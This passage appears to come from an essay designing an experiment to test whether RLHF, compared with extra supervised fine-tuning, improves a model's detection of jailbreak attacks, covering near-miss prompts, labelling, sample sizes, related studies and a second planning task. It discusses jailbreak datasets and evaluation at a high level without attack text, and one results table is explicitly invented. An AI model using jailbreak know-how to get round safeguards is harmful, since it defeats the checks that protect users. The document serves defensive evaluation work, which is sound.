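The team should pair each attack with a harmless near-miss of similar length and style. Some near-misses should keep the attack's form but have an innocent aim, such as an elaborate role-play about planning a wedding. Others should keep its subject but ask a legitimate question. An evaluator that reacts only to strange formats or alarming words will wrongly flag many of these near-misses. The team should also use many kinds of attack, perhaps 30 with 30 prompts each, because 900 variations on one trick would test little more than that trick.

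### Who decides what counts as an attack

Careless labels could ruin the experiment. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined older collections of requests that chatbots are supposed to refuse. Of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular collection, 24 were about making bombs. Another collection included a medical question that referred to symptoms without listing them, and a third included a question about a drug that is legal in many places and that GPT-4 readily discussed.

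Souly and colleagues filtered seven sources with 1,311 requests in total and kept 92, or 7%. Only 25 came from AdvBench. Many of the rejected requests were vague, unanswerable or not really forbidden, but the filters also removed near-duplicates and requests with answers too dangerous to publish.

Mislabelled near-misses would distort the results most. Suppose 10% of the prompts labelled harmless are really attacks. An evaluator with perfect judgement would flag all of them and so have a measured false-alarm rate of 10%. To bring that down to 5%, the team would have to raise the threshold until the evaluator missed about half of the real attacks, which would reduce its measured hit rate to about 50%.

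At least five people should label each prompt independently, using the same policy as the models, because they will often disagree. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to label prompts that were difficult for an automatic classifier. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the prompts are harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that two people agree on about 78% of them. The new labels matched those in the original dataset only 72% of the time.

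How often labellers agree limits the accuracy the test can measure. To estimate that limit, a second panel of five should label a sample of the prompts. If the two panels' majority labels agree on 92% of the sample, the team can't treat a rise in a model's accuracy from 92% to 95% as better judgement, because the model may only be matching the first panel's habits more closely.

Prompts that split the panel three to two are the most ill-defined part of the task, so the team shouldn't discard them. The main comparison can use prompts that at least four people agreed on. For the rest, the team can compare each model's probability of "attack" with the share of people who chose that label.

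Models may also ignore the policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they rarely changed their evaluations when the definition of safety differed from what they already assumed. Changing one rule for a small part of the test would show which checkpoints apply the policy.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) instead labels an attack by its effect. It combines a suspicious template with ten harmful requests and counts the template as a jailbreak if a model's replies contain at least five kinds of harm. This reduces the role of opinion, but the label depends on which model receives the attack, and it leaves out attempts that fail. Scoring the replies can also introduce errors. Souly and colleagues found that a program that searched for refusal phrases scored jailbreaks 0.48 higher than human raters did,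 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How many prompts

Suppose the extra-SFT copy catches 80% of new attacks and the RLHF copy 85%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. If each copy gets its own set of attacks, the number needed per copy is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{(0.85 - 0.80)^2} \approx 900$$

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

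Giving both copies the same attacks usually reduces the number, because only the attacks on which they disagree tell them apart. If $D$ is the share of attacks that one copy catches and the other misses, then

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (D - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2}$$

| Attacks on which the copies disagree | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 15% | about 460 |
| 20% | about 620 |
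| 29% (unrelated mistakes) | about 900 |

It is still worth using 900. If the copies disagreed on 15% of attacks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points, so a result near zero would rule out a 5-point gain. Souly and colleagues calculate that StrongREJECT's 313 requests are enough to measure one jailbreak's success to within about 5 points with 90% confidence, but 313 would be too few here unless the copies disagreed on only about 10% of attacks.

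These calculations treat the threshold as exact, but the team has to estimate it from the near-misses. With 900 near-misses, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% could reflect a true rate from 3.6% to 6.4%. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, a true hit rate of 80% could come out anywhere between about 75% and 83%. Some of this error cancels because both copies are tested on the same near-misses. Writing four near-misses for each attack would halve the remaining error.

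### What each explanation predicts

The team also asks readers to approve or reject the models' explanations without seeing the labels. The explanations then predict different patterns:

| Explanation | RLHF copy against extra-SFT copy: new attacks, same false-alarm rate | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning from RLHF | RLHF copy catches more, mainly with written reasoning | Its reasoning also helps the extra-SFT copy |
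| Other training | No difference | Both copies beat the base model |
| Easier access | RLHF copy leads without examples, but hardly at all with them | Examples or majority votes bring the base model close to the tuned ones |
| Changed threshold | No difference | At its default threshold, the RLHF copy flags more attacks and more near-misses |
| Persuasive answers | No difference | Readers approve more of the RLHF copy's explanations, including those for wrong verdicts |
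| Prior exposure | Little or no difference | A clear lead on older attacks |

More than one explanation can be true. Here is an invented result for new attacks, with written reasoning:

| Version | Hits at default threshold | False alarms at default threshold | Hits at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| After SFT | 84% | 10% | 74% |
| After more SFT | 86% | 8% | 80% |
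| After RLHF instead | 94% | 17% | 81% |

A study that compared only the base model and the RLHF copy would find a large, real improvement, from 46% to 81% at the same false-alarm rate. But more SFT achieves almost the same result. The RLHF copy's 8-point lead over the copy given more SFT at the default threshold comes almost entirely from flagging problems more readily. At matched thresholds, its lead is 1 point with a margin of error of 2.5 points, which would count against the claim for this task.

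The team should decide in advance which results would count for or against the claim. One reasonable rule is that the claim gains support if the RLHF copy's lead is clearly above zero in all three training runs and its reasoning also helps the other copy, and loses support if the margin of error excludes a 5-point gain.

### The closest published experiments

No published experiment seems to combine all these features. Laubrock's comes closest. It uses identical prompts for base and tuned models, scores taken from token probabilities, unpublished texts, and checkpoints from several stages. It also includes a small branching experiment, in which copies of one base model were trained on the same conversations plus either correct, misleading or random judgements of texts. But it doesn't test jailbreak detection, and no branch replaces RLHF with more SFT.

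*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* compares base and tuned models as judges of harmful replies. On one dataset, the area under the ROC curve was 0.778 for the Granite base model, 0.719 for the same model with four examples, and 0.875 for the tuned version. But the tuned model got longer instructions that defined harm, and the version with examples had to answer with different words, so the differences in score could come partly from the prompts.

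Ferrao and colleagues compared SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for classifying prompts. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded a correct description of the user's intent had the best average result. They trained the models on the task itself, so the result doesn't show whether general RLHF would improve performance on it.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model with a separate RLHF stage at the end of its training. That stage raised the model's win rate in a creative writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%, while its scores on three web search tests stayed about the same or fell slightly. But the reward came from an AI judge without new human annotation, so this wasn't RLHF in the strict sense, and there was no comparison branch with extra supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

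### A second task with a different key

Even a clear result on jailbreaks would not establish a general claim, because detecting them requires suspicion, which many other open problems don't require. Testing only one task can also be misleading. In Laubrock's study, tuning hurt judgements of AI text on average but helped with negated statements, so two researchers who each ran only one of these tests could have drawn opposite conclusions.

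A suitable second task is planning from an incomplete brief, where the model has to choose a hall for an event and draw up a schedule. Many plans would be acceptable, and the brief doesn't say whether the model may ask questions, so the goal and the permitted steps are both partly open. A program writes each brief from a list of facts and leaves one out. In half the briefs, the missing fact matters. For example, the brief might not say whether any guests use wheelchairs when some of the halls have stairs. In the other half, the same fact is missing but doesn't matter, for example because every hall has level access.

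This pairing follows Dong and colleagues, who asked models about the same tool in opposite situations, such as a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Both situations require the same knowledge, but a model can't succeed in both by always giving the same answer. In this test, a model that always asks about wheelchairs would fail half the briefs.

The program that wrote the briefs also scores the replies. When the missing fact matters, a reply is good if the model asks for the fact or states an assumption about it. When the fact doesn't matter, a reply is good if the model gives a plan that fits the constraints without asking. The team can also ask the model whether the brief contains enough information and read the answer as a probability, so it can match thresholds as before.

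The program can't credit a sensible question its author didn't foresee, and a panel of people may share a mistaken idea of what an attack looks like. If the RLHF copy does better on both tasks, a fault in one scoring key is unlikely to explain the result.

Two tasks are a small sample. If RLHF were as likely to hurt as to help on any given task, it would help on both a quarter of the time. Five successes in five tasks would happen by chance about 3% of the time, provided the team chose the tasks before seeing any results. The team would also have to repeat the experiment with a model from another developer, since these results could depend on how the institute trained Olmo 3 before the two branches split.
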